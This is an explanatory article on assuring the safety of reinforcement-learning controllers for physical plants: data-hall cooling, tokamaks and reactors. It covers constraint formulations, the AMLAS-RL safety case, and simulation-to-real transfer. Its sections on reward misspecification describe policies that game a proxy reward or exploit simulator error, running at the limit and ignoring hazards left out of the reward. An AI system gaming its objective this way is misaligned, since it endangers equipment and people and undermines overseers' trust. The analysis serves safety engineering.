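# Safety assurance for learned controllers in physical infrastructure

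## Learned controllers, plant control layers and safety assurance

A learned controller turns measurements into commands using a mapping acquired through training rather than written by an engineer. Such controllers have held the plasma in research tokamaks (ring-shaped machines that confine very hot gas with magnetic fields), chosen settings for cooling equipment in large buildings and in Google's data centres, and run small parts of a chemical plant and of a research reactor at Purdue University. Safety assurance is the work of producing evidence that a controller is safe enough to connect to real equipment and to leave connected. Engineers call the controlled equipment the plant, whether it is a chiller installation, a tokamak or a distillation column. They had methods for controlling plants and protecting people from them long before neural networks were used as controllers.

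### Feedback control

A household thermostat measures the room temperature and compares it with a target, the setpoint. It switches the heater on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. The heater's effect shows up in the next measurement, which closes the loop. Because the heater is either fully on or fully off, the temperature keeps swinging a little above and below the setpoint. The designer accepts this swing to keep the control rule simple.

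A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller replaces the switch with a graded command. It works from the error $e(t)$, the setpoint minus the measurement, and adds three terms:

$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i \int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

The proportional term reacts to the current error, the integral term accounts for past errors, and the derivative term predicts future errors by straight-line extrapolation (Åström and Hägglund, 2019). The integral term keeps growing as long as any error remains, so a loop that settles normally settles on the setpoint. Engineers tune the three gains $K_p$, $K_i$ and $K_d$, because gains that are too high make the loop oscillate and gains that are too low make it sluggish. In a 2002 survey of more than eleven thousand controllers in refining, chemicals, and pulp and paper, 97% of the regulatory controllers used PID feedback (quoted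 in Åström and Murray, *Feedback Systems*, 2020).

Model predictive control (MPC) uses a mathematical model of the plant to choose commands. At each step, the controller takes the latest measurements, predicts how the plant would respond to different sequences of commands, and finds the sequence that best meets the control objective while keeping every predicted temperature or pressure within its limits. It sends only the first command to the plant, then repeats the calculation with new measurements. An MPC controller can therefore act now on a problem the model predicts in an hour, which a PID controller cannot do. Refineries and chemical plants use MPC, mostly with linear models fitted to plant data. The limits are written as explicit inequalities that an auditor can read, but they constrain only the predictions, so the real plant stays within them only to the extent that the model is accurate.

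### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) produces the control rule by trial and error. In the standard formulation, which Rose-Hulman's *The Reinforcement Learning Problem* (2020) takes from the textbook by Sutton and Barto, time runs in discrete steps. At step $t$ the controller receives some representation of the state $s_t$ and issues an action $a_t$. One step later the plant (or a simulator standing in for it) is in a new state $s_{t+1}$, and the training program pays out a numerical reward $r_{t+1}$. The policy, $\pi$, is the function that turns states into actions. In recent work it is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its weights to raise the expected value of the discounted sum

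$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes early rewards count for more than late ones. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps later has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one. Those 100 steps last a hundredth of a second for a controller that acts 10,000 times a second, and more than eight hours for one that acts every five minutes. Compressor wear that appears after a month has almost no effect on either controller's total discounted reward, unless the designer includes a penalty for it in the immediate reward.

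*Magnetic Control of Tokamak Plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tracey, 2023) describes training a controller with an actor-critic method. One network, the critic, estimates how much future reward follows from a given action in a given state. Training shifts the actor, which is the policy itself, towards actions with high estimates. The team trained both in a simulator because training on the machine was impractical. Only the actor is deployed on the plant, so the critic can use information during training that no real sensor supplies.

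The sum above does not rule out any action. Su, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, point out that conventional RL has no effective way to handle constraints, so a policy can enter unsafe regions during training or issue unsafe actions in use. They report that subtracting a penalty from the reward for each violation often fails to enforce hard physical limits. Capping the discounted sum or the average of a safety cost still allows a short, large violation in an otherwise safe run, and a brief peak in pressure can burst a vessel even when the average pressure is low. Su and colleagues note that most limits in power systems have to hold at every instant.

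### The layers of a plant

An industrial plant rarely depends on one controller. The bottom layer consists of field devices, which include sensors that measure a temperature or a flow and actuators, such as valves, breakers and motors, that change it. Basic control loops, many of them PID, connect the sensors to the actuators. A supervisory layer above them sends setpoints to the loops and collects their data. According to the 2023 guide to industrial control security from NIST, the US standards institute, engineers sometimes nest loops so that one supplies the setpoint of another, and cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes. Operators watch the process on screens, adjust setpoints and respond to alarms.

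Human operators are an unreliable last safeguard. In its guidance on control systems, HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, assumes that an operator fails to take the correct action about one time in ten, even in a well-designed system. It will accept one in a hundred if exceptional care is taken over alarms, instructions and training.

Hazardous plants therefore also have a protection system, with its own sensors, logic and valves or breakers. A trip detects that the plant has crossed a limit and forces it into a safe state. An interlock blocks commands that could lead to a hazard, whether they come from an operator or the control system. HSE asks for enough independence that one fault cannot disable both control and protection, and for an analysis of anything the two share, including power supplies and maintenance staff. Complete separation was once the norm, but NIST describes newer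 products that combine control and safety functions, sometimes in a single device, although the safety part must still meet IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for such systems.

The last layer contains no computer. A relief valve opens when the pressure on it is high enough, and a bund, the wall around a storage tank, holds whatever leaks out.

### Where a learned controller can sit

How much damage a bad command can do depends on where in this stack the learned controller's output goes.

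| Position | Output | What stands between the output and the equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Suggested setpoints on a screen | An operator, the basic loops, protection |
| Supervisory controller | Setpoints, sent automatically | Limits on the setpoints, the basic loops, protection |
| Tuner | Gains of a PID controller | The PID formula, protection |
| Direct controller | Commands to actuators | Protection |

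A learned controller might choose the chilled-water temperature for a building. If it picks a poor value, the existing control loops still operate the valves, the chiller's own cut-outs still apply, and the building warms up slowly enough for somebody to notice. A range check on the setpoint takes one line of code. The controller can still do damage, because a setpoint that moves back and forth within the permitted range can start and stop a chiller until it wears out.

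In process control, the cautious way to use reinforcement learning (RL) is to have it tune a PID controller. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes many RL approaches to basic control loops that augment the PID controller rather than replace it. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating, ventilation and air conditioning, treats RL either as a supervisor that tunes PID loops or as the control policy itself. *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024) tested tuning in simulation, using a policy that adjusts the gains of a built-in PID controller. On partly unfamiliar setpoints, it did better than both a plain RL policy and a PID controller with fixed gains. The fixed gains had been optimised on the training setpoints, so the test favoured any controller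 that could adapt. Such a controller is easier to review because an engineer can still recognise the PID formula inside it, but a policy that only tunes gains can still make a stable loop oscillate if it chooses them badly.

The tokamak policy that Tracey describes controlled the plasma directly, taking 92 measurements and commanding the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. A single network replaced the separate loops for plasma current, position and shape. No operator can approve commands at that rate, so any check on them has to be automatic too.

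### Hazard, safe state, verification and validation

Harm is injury to people or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard is a potential source of harm. A pressurized solvent tank is a hazard even if it never leaks.

A safe state is a condition of the plant in which the hazard cannot lead to harm, or is very unlikely to. For many machines, removing the power is enough. HSE separates such passive actions from active ones, which need something to keep running, such as emergency cooling or injecting a chemical that stops a reaction. Active protection depends on power, water or compressed air, and the event that caused the emergency may have cut these off. Switching off the learned controller is therefore an adequate plan only if somebody has worked out what the plant will do next.

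Verification and validation are different checks. According to the 2022 safety glossary of the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, verification typically assesses the results of one activity against its inputs, such as a design against its specification. Validation typically assesses the finished product against its objectives and requirements for its intended use, and may call for more judgement. Suppose a specification requires the chilled-water setpoint to stay between 6 and 12 °C. Verification would show that the controller never leaves that range, while validation would show that the building stays cool through a hot August. A controller can pass verification and fail validation if the specified range is wrong.

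Verification and validation also apply to simulators. Model verification checks whether the code correctly implements the intended equations, and model validation compares the predictions with observations of the real system. The IAEA, writing about underground waste disposal, adds that a model cannot be validated for conditions that nobody can observe. The same limit applies to a simulator of accidents that no one would stage on a real plant.

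Certification is a formal statement, usually from an outside body, that a product or an organisation meets a named standard. It relies on evidence from verification and validation and cannot replace either.

### Safety integrity levels

The international standard IEC 61508 defines four levels of required reliability for safety functions, called safety integrity levels (SILs). The measure of reliability depends on how often the function has to act, and HSE sets the threshold at once a year. For a function that acts less often, the measure is the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it fails to act when needed. For one that acts more often or continuously, the measure is the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

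| SIL | Average PFD (low demand) | Risk reduction (low demand) | Dangerous failures per hour (high demand or continuous) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 times | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 times | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A SIL applies to a complete safety function, from sensor to valve, so the term "SIL 2 software" is imprecise. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a workshop by a cross-industry group, works through a pressure trip that has three transmitters with two-out-of-three voting, duplicated electronics, and two valves, either of which is sufficient. The first calculation gives a PFD of 1.29 × 10⁻³, a risk reduction factor of 777. After allowances for faults that affect several transmitters at once and for yearly tests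 that miss some failures, the factor drops to 295, still within SIL 2. In that calculation, the valves contribute about 80% of the PFD and the electronics less than 0.1%.

Ordinary control systems sit outside these bands. HSE treats a continuously operating control system as safety-related once its owner relies on a failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is about one failure in eleven years of running. An owner who keeps the learned controller on the ordinary side of that line avoids the SIL requirements for it, but the controller still affects the risk, because its failures place demands on the protection system. Suppose a conventional controller pushes the plant to its trip limit once in ten years and the trip has a PFD of 0.005. The two together fail about once in 2,000 years. Put in a learned controller that reaches the limit every month, leave the trip alone, and the same multiplication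 gives a failure every 17 years or so. (By then the trip is acting far more than once a year, so the low-demand column no longer applies to it at all.)

### Why ordinary software methods fall short

The workshop's calculations cover random hardware failures. A neural network does not wear out, but if its weights produce a wrong response to some combination of measurements, it will give that response every time the combination occurs. Engineers call such faults systematic, and IEC 61508 addresses them in software through a managed process of specification, design, review and testing.

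That process relies on tracing written requirements to code, which a reviewer cannot do for a trained policy. For a conventional program, an engineer writes a requirement, such as "close the inlet valve if the level passes 90%", and a reviewer finds and checks the lines of code that implement it. For an RL policy, the designer writes a reward. Nobody has written down what the controller should do when, for example, the flow falls while the outdoor temperature rises. That behavior is encoded in the weights, and a reviewer could read every one of them without finding it. Tracey's comparison of PID and RL controllers notes that a PID controller's parameters usually have a clear relation to its performance, and lists RL as a "Black-box agent". He also concedes that the RL controller is not certain to settle exactly on target under outside disturbances, a guarantee that integral action nominally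 provides.

The controller's behaviour also depends on its training conditions. A policy trained on a simulator with clean heat exchangers has never encountered fouled ones. Su and colleagues warn that differences between simulator and plant can make the policy violate constraints that it satisfies in theory. Changes to a learned controller are also hard to verify. A programmer who edits one line of code can often show which functions the edit affects, but retraining may change every weight, so the old test results may not hold for the new controller.

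Learned controllers also have an advantage, because engineers can check some of them in two ways that are impossible with a human operator. A policy with frozen weights and no random element is a fixed mathematical function, so engineers can run it millions of times in simulation and, for some networks, prove bounds on its output.

### What a failure costs

The amount of this evidence an owner needs depends on the plant. In a cooling plant, the likely losses are to equipment and service, such as a damaged compressor, an uncomfortable office or servers that shut down when they overheat. Su and colleagues find that RL work on real energy systems is relatively rare and mainly in low-risk settings such as building energy management, while work on power grids mostly stays in simulation.

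An elongated plasma in a tokamak is vertically unstable. If the controller stops correcting the plasma's position, it quickly loses control, and the plasma can strike the wall and put heavy heat and magnetic loads on the vessel. The damage may stop a research programme for months, but it mostly affects the machine and its owner.

A fission reactor adds radiation, which can harm people who never agreed to the experiment. Its fuel also keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. The safe state of a large power reactor therefore requires cooling that works long after the control system, learned or conventional, has stopped working.

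## From plant hazards to a safety case

Before a learned controller can be tested for safety, the things it must prevent have to be written down as requirements that a test can check. These requirements come from a hazard analysis of the plant. The developer must then build each one into training, through the reward or as a separate constraint, and the owner must argue from evidence that the trained policy meets it. A requirement can be lost or weakened at any of these handovers, which is easiest to see on a plant small enough to check by hand.

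### Hazard analysis of a small data hall

Take an invented data hall in which the air must stay at or below 27 °C. (The simulated data centre in *Agile Reinforcement Learning through Separable Neural Architecture and Applications* (2026) has the same upper limit.) Every five minutes the controller picks a cooling effort $u$ between 0 and 1, and the next temperature is

$$T_{t+1} = T_t + 0.5 - 1.3\,u_t$$

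The servers add 0.5 °C per step and full cooling removes 1.3 °C, so an effort of about 0.385 holds the temperature steady. With the cooling off, the air warms from 24 to 27 °C in half an hour.

Nancy Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats accidents as failures of control rather than as chains of component failures. The analyst lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them, draws the control loops, and then examines how each command could cause a hazard. A command can cause one if it is missing, if it is given, if it comes too early or too late, or if it lasts too long or ends too soon. The analyst then works out why that might happen and writes a requirement to prevent it. In the hall, the loss is damaged or stopped servers, the hazard is air above 27 °C, and the only command is the cooling effort.

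If the temperature sensor sticks at 22 °C, the controller keeps getting a cool reading and may leave the cooling off while the real temperature climbs by 0.5 °C per step. If the cooler itself fails, the temperature climbs just as fast and no command helps. If a load surge doubles the servers' heat to 1.0 °C per step, full cooling still lowers the temperature by 0.3 °C per step, so the controller can handle the surge if it reacts soon enough. If the servers' heat exceeds 1.3 °C per step, full cooling can't keep up, so the operating envelope has to exclude such loads.

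Three requirements cover these cases:

1. With the sensor and cooler working and the heat load at 0.5 °C per step, air that starts at or below 25.5 °C stays there at every step.
2. If the heat load then jumps to any value up to 1.0 °C per step, the air stays at or below 27 °C at every step.
3. Within ten minutes of the sensor sticking or the cooler failing, a fallback controller takes over that has its own sensor and can shut servers down.

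The 25.5 °C figure follows from the third requirement. Ten minutes without cooling adds 1.0 °C, so the fallback controller takes over with the hall at 26.5 °C and one step to spare. This arithmetic assumes one fault at a time. A stuck sensor during a surge could add 2.0 °C in the same ten minutes and exceed the limit, so somebody who knows the plant has to decide whether that combination is rare enough to leave out.

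Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, adapted the method to trained policies. They split the task into phases and tested each phase under disturbances, because an analyst cannot draw the control structure inside a neural network. In still air, their simulated delivery drone got past a tree in all 20 test flights. The success rate was 95% in a wind of 4.5 metres per second, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18. These results led to an operating envelope with winds up to 4.5 metres per second, and to changes to the training, with more wind and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. The paper does not report how the retrained drone performed.

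The envelope looks too wide, because even in still air the drone came closer to the tree than the required 0.25 metres, and the success rate did not reflect this. If the 95% is also based on 20 flights, then one flight failed, which is compatible with a true failure rate above 20%.

### Turning a requirement into a constraint

The usual formal home for a safety requirement in RL is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). As Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set it out, a CMDP adds a safety cost $c$ and a budget $d$ to an ordinary RL problem. The problem is then

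$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d, \qquad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

where $J_r$ is the expected discounted reward. For the hall, the reward could be $-u$, to save energy, and the cost could be 1 at every step with the air above 27 °C and 0 otherwise.

Most training methods fold the constraint into the objective with a multiplier $\lambda$:

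$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\,\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big)$$

Training alternates between improving the policy for the current $\lambda$ and adjusting $\lambda$. It raises $\lambda$ if the policy is above the constraint limit and lowers it if the policy is below, with $\alpha$ setting the size of the change. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as "a learned price of constraint violation".

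A plain penalty works like the Lagrangian method, except that the developer fixes its weight in advance and can easily get it wrong. The cooling effort needed to hold the temperature carries a penalty of 0.385 per step, so if the developer sets the penalty for each step above 27 °C at 0.3, the best policy is never to cool. The Lagrangian method would keep raising the second penalty in response to the violations.

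But the multiplier update adds up past errors, as the integral term of a PID controller does, and it overshoots for the same reason. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the multiplier lags behind the policy, so that training swings between policies that break the constraint and policies that are far too cautious. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel added proportional and derivative terms in 2020 to damp the swings, but according to Zhang and colleagues this often does no better in practice than the plain update. The policy that a developer freezes at the end of training may therefore come from a bad part of a swing, so a satisfactory average over the training run is no evidence that this policy meets the constraint.

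### What an average permits

Suppose the owner of the hall accepts air above 27 °C in 0.1% of steps. A year has 105,120 five-minute steps, so this allows about 105 steps, or 8.8 hours, above the limit, and they can all be consecutive. Starting from 27 °C, the controller could switch the cooling off for 65 steps, let the air reach 59.5 °C, and then cool at full effort. The air would return to the limit after 105 steps above it, and the year would still meet the constraint. (Real servers would have shut down long before the air got that hot, and the simple equation would no longer describe a real hall.) The cost function above penalizes 59.5 °C and 27.1 °C equally. Penalizing each degree above the limit would help, but a controller could still offset one severe excursion by keeping the air within the limit for the rest of the year.

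Averages suit some limits. Su and colleagues give the example of certain voltage and line-capacity limits that operators may let a grid exceed temporarily.

An owner who wants no violations at all could limit the probability of ever leaving the safe range. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this is not equivalent to limiting the expected total cost. The probability of at least one violation can never exceed the expected number of violations, and Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to replace a limit on the probability with a limit on the expected total cost. But to hold the chance of any violation in a year to 1% this way, the hall's budget has to shrink from 105 steps a year to 0.01, roughly ten thousand times less. A policy that just met that budget would break the limit in one step per century of simulated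 running, so violations would be too rare in training or testing to learn much from. Mestres and colleagues train against the probability directly and have run the resulting policies on a humanoid robot and a small drone, although they say that their implementation does not meet all the assumptions behind their safety guarantee.

Constraints on tail risk apply only to the worst outcomes. The usual measure is the conditional value-at-risk, which *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) defines as the expected value in the tail of the distribution, beyond a chosen cut-off. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes its use against rare but severe outcomes, such as the side effects of a treatment. In the hall, the measure could be applied to each day's highest excess over 27 °C. If 364 days never exceed 27 °C and one day peaks at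 59.5 °C, the mean excess is only 0.09 °C, while the mean over the worst 1% of days is 8.9 °C. A tail constraint would catch that year but miss a rarer disaster. If the same excursion had a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each day, it would add just 0.03 °C to the tail average.

A hard limit applies at every step, with no budget for violations. Zhang and colleagues train a controller towards such a limit by learning a separate multiplier for each state, so that training penalizes violations more heavily in dangerous states. This method still relies on training, and Su and colleagues note that Lagrangian methods, like penalties, do not guarantee compliance.

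| Form | Condition for the data hall | A year with one excursion to 59.5 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Each step above 27 °C costs $w$ | Costs $105w$, and the optimiser decides whether that is worth paying |
| Average constraint | At most 0.1% of steps above 27 °C | Passes |
| Tail constraint | Mean excess over the worst 1% of days at most 1 °C | Fails, at 8.9 °C |
| Hard limit | No step above 27 °C | Fails at the first step |

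Hard limits on a controller's actions are much easier to guarantee than hard limits on future sensor readings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), discussing live trials in two commercial buildings, notes that a policy can satisfy the first kind by construction but can only predict whether it will meet the second. Clamping the output keeps $u$ between 0 and 1. Keeping $T$ below 27 °C depends on how the hall responds, so guaranteeing that limit requires a proof about a model of the hall or a check on every action while the controller runs.

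### Rewards that leave out a hazard

All of these forms limit only what the developer has put into the simulator and the cost function. Suppose the developer trains the hall's controller with a constant load, a perfect sensor and a huge penalty for any time step above 27 °C. Because discounting gives later cooling less weight than immediate cooling, the best policy lets the air warm to exactly 27 °C and holds it there, never breaking the limit in training.

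Then the load doubles. The next reading is 27.5 °C, and even at full effort the hall needs two more steps to get back under the limit. The policy had already been breaking the first requirement by running above 25.5 °C, but it earned no reward for keeping a margin because no event in the simulator made one necessary.

Published simulations show the same tendency to operate near the limit. In *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control* (2024), a learned controller for a simulated data centre earned a higher average reward than a rule-based one, but apparently with more temperature violations. Most of the violations were small. Saving power means running close to the edge of the permitted range, and under the reward used, the savings outweighed occasional violations.

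In the formal account given by *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), the designer has a true objective $R^*$ but can only write down a proxy $\hat{R}$, and reward hacking occurs when the proxy rates an action in some state far above its true value. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) classifies the ways a proxy can go wrong. The proxy can give the right goals the wrong weights, or measure a goal by the wrong quantity, as when average vehicle speed stands in for congestion. It can also cover only part of the domain, which is closest to what happened in the hall. The same mistake is easy to make with temperature sensors, because a hall that averages 25 °C may contain a rack at 32 °C. One method reviewed in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) measured compliance at each rack instead of assuming a uniform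 temperature.

More training does not necessarily fix a bad proxy. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds that, across a wide range of simulated problems, optimising a proxy often improves performance on the true objective at first and then worsens it. A half-trained policy that cooled the hall more than necessary would have handled the surge without trouble.

Developers can also take a requirement out of the reward and enforce it separately. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* describes a controller that enforces minimum ventilation this way, so air quality no longer depends on what the policy has learned. The data-centre review reports that copying an existing controller first and then correcting unsafe actions led to far fewer temperature violations than adjusting the reward. Both methods work only for hazards that someone has already identified.

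### From requirements to an argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, gives developers a process for building a safety case for a machine-learning component. The process takes the system's safety requirements and risk targets as inputs and runs alongside development in six stages. Each stage ends with part of the argument, written from a template, and together these parts form the component's safety case.

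Hawkins and colleagues wrote AMLAS mainly for supervised learning, in which a model learns from a fixed set of labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025), also from York, adapts it to RL as AMLAS-RL.

| Stage | Main inputs | Main outputs | Change from AMLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its environment and the learned component | Safety requirements for the component | None |
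| 2. Safety requirements | Output of stage 1 | RL safety requirements | Requirements describe whole runs, since a single action seldom shows whether behaviour is safe |
| 3. Data management | RL safety requirements | Data requirements with a justification; plans for training, internal testing and verification | Three plans replace three datasets |
| 4. Model learning | RL safety requirements; training and internal test plans | Trained policy; development log; internal test results | The log includes the reward and any cost function |
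| 5. Verification | RL safety requirements; verification plan; trained policy | Verification results and log | Tests follow the new plan and look for reward hacking |
| 6. Deployment | System safety requirements; system and environment descriptions; policy; operating scenarios | Integration test results; log of erroneous behaviour | The log covers sequences of states |

In the data hall, stage 1 would assign the first two requirements to the learned controller and the third to the fallback equipment. AMLAS encourages this division because a conventional backup can reduce what has to be shown about the learned component. The top claim is that the policy meets requirements 1 and 2 throughout its operating envelope. It is supported by separate claims about performance (the air stays at or below 25.5 °C in normal running) and robustness (it stays at or below 27 °C through a surge), each with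 its own test results or proofs. The argument assumes that the system requirements are right, and the evidence for that belongs in the safety case for the whole system.

The largest change is in stage 3. An RL policy generates its own data as it acts, so there is no fixed dataset to inspect. Imrie and colleagues instead apply the AMLAS criteria for data (relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness) to the simulator and the training plan. The simulator has to reproduce the plant's behaviour, cover the operating envelope and supply inputs that resemble those of the real sensors. The training plan has to make the policy revisit important states often enough. It also specifies when a simulated run ends, and tokamak teams use this rule to keep training away from conditions the machine must avoid. A separate team writes the verification plan, and the developers do not see it while they build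 the policy.

### The wheeled vehicle

Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated toy problem, in which a two-wheeled vehicle has to reach a goal while avoiding one obstacle and eight unsafe zones, all at random positions. It takes 48 range readings and sets the speed of each wheel. Stage 1 produced three requirements: reach the goal before the energy runs out with a probability of at least 0.6, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and collide with the obstacle in no more than 10% of missions. The developers rewarded progress towards the goal and penalised collisions and time in the zones.

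| | Internal test (1,000 runs) | General verification (500 runs) | Starting near the obstacle (250 runs) | Model checking (from 5,000 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal in time | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Mean time in unsafe zones (steps) | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Collided | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The verification team computed the results in the last column from a simplified probabilistic model of the vehicle, which it built from 5,000 further runs. The policy passed every test except the targeted one, in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle and the policy missed the first two requirements. Imrie and colleagues recommend going back to stage 3, so the example never reaches deployment, which they describe only hypothetically.

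The targeted test is the best argument for the method, since it found a problem that 500 random runs had missed. The passes are weaker evidence. The sampling error on 60.2% of 1,000 runs is plus or minus about three percentage points, so the true success rate may well be below the required 60%. (Likewise, 57.6% of 250 runs does not prove that the vehicle misses the target.) The requirement on unsafe zones has a more serious problem. Stage 1 set a limit on the time in each mission, because the team's hazard analysis found that about 20 steps in the zones put the cargo at substantial risk, but the stage 4 tests compare 20 with the *mean* over all missions. A mean of 15.94 could include many missions of 30 or 40 steps.

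The paper also contains two slips that an independent reviewer should catch. As printed, the reward formula subtracts a negative cost, so a collision would earn the vehicle 10 points, and the model-checking formulas swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle. The results make sense only if these are printing errors.

A toy example leaves out the hardest part of the job, which is showing that the simulator matches a real system. Imrie and colleagues say their simulator captures the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly, but this is true only because no real vehicle exists. They plan to repeat the exercise with a physical robot that trains in simulation first.

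## Transfer from simulation to the real plant in fusion experiments

Fusion researchers, unlike Imrie and colleagues, test their controllers on real machines. They train a controller in simulation, run it on a tokamak for part of a discharge (one pulse of plasma, also called a shot, which usually lasts a few seconds), and then compare the plasma's behavior with the simulator's predictions. Teams have done this on TCV in Lausanne, DIII-D in San Diego and EXL-50U in China. These comparisons are the best public evidence of how well learned controllers transfer from simulation to a real plant.

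### Sources of the simulation gap

When the controller takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, the plant moves to state $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$. The simulator predicts $\hat f(s_t, a_t; \theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for parameters such as the plasma's electrical resistance. The simulation gap is the difference between the two. Part of it comes from wrong values of $\theta$, which better measurements can correct. Another part comes from physics missing from $\hat f$, which no value of $\theta$ can fully make up for.

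Small timing errors matter in a tokamak because an elongated plasma is unstable. In the most elongated plasma of the 2022 TCV experiments, the vertical instability had a growth rate of about 1,400 per second, so an uncorrected displacement would grow by about 15% in each 0.1-millisecond control step and double in about half a millisecond. If the real sensors and power supplies take half a millisecond longer to respond than the simulated ones, each correction arrives when the displacement is about twice as large as it would have been in training.

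Sensor signals can also differ between the simulator and the real plant. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, checked their simulator by replaying two recorded discharges with the machine's ordinary PID controller. To match the recordings, they had to multiply the position signal by 2.6 for one discharge and 2.3 for the other, and add noise. Without those changes, the simulated plasma in the second case made large excursions or escaped control, while the real plasma had only oscillated. Because the factor was fitted separately to each discharge, the right value for a future discharge is not known in advance.

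The software between sensor and controller can also differ. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (2026) reports on a policy that controlled how fast different parts of a real plasma rotated. The rotation followed its targets, but with persistent errors. The policy's commands to the actuators differed considerably in size between simulation and experiment, mainly because the two used different programs to estimate rotation.

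Training can also make the gap worse. Let $J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) = J_{\text{real}}(\pi) + \varepsilon(\pi)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the amount by which the simulator overstates the performance of policy $\pi$. Training favours policies with a high $J_{\text{sim}}$, which can come from good control or from a large $\varepsilon$. This is the proxy-reward problem again, with the simulator as the proxy. One defence is to check the trained policy in a simulator that it did not train in. *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (2026) trains its policy in a simulator called NSFsim, then compares it with the conventional controller in GSevolve, an independent simulator that connects to DIII-D's actual control system, and only then runs it on the machine. This check will catch a policy that depends on a quirk of NSFsim, but it will miss any error the two simulators share, and both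 use the same equation for the balance of forces in the plasma.

### Training a policy for TCV

The policy that Tracey describes, with its 92 measurements and 19 coils, comes from experiments that he, Jonas Degrave, Federico Felici and colleagues at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center published in 2022. Their simulator, FGE, treats the coils and the metal vessel as electrical circuits with known, constant resistance. It assumes that the plasma is always in force balance,

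$$\mathbf{J} \times \mathbf{B} = \nabla p,$$

so the magnetic force on the plasma current exactly offsets the pressure gradient. One further circuit equation gives the total plasma current.

FGE does not model how heat and current move through the plasma. In a real discharge, heating changes how pressure and current are distributed between the centre and the edge. FGE instead represents both distributions with polynomials that have two free parameters, $\beta_p$ for the pressure relative to the magnetic pressure and $q_A$ for how sharply the current peaks in the middle. It also treats the plasma as the same all the way round the ring, so it cannot simulate tearing instabilities, in which magnetic field lines break and reconnect into islands. These instabilities are a leading cause of disruptions (sudden losses of the plasma).

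The team accepted these omissions to save computing time, but FGE is still slow. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) report in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* that each simulation step takes roughly two seconds on one processor core. Simulating one second of plasma therefore takes about five hours. Degrave and colleagues ran 5,000 copies of the simulator in parallel and generally trained a policy in one to three days.

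Each simulated run started from a plasma that the team had reconstructed from an earlier TCV discharge. The training program then drew the plasma's resistance, $\beta_p$ and $q_A$ at random and held them fixed until the run ended. It did not pass the values to the policy, since no sensor measures them directly. This technique is called domain randomisation, and it changes the training objective to

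$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta)}\big[J(\pi;\theta)\big],$$

where $p(\theta)$ is the distribution the parameters come from. The team took the ranges from past experiments and used a log-uniform distribution, which makes a value between 1 and 2 as likely as one between 2 and 4. One set of weights then has to cope with the whole range. The objective is still an average, though, so it can hide poor control on a rare combination of parameters, and values outside the ranges play no part in training at all.

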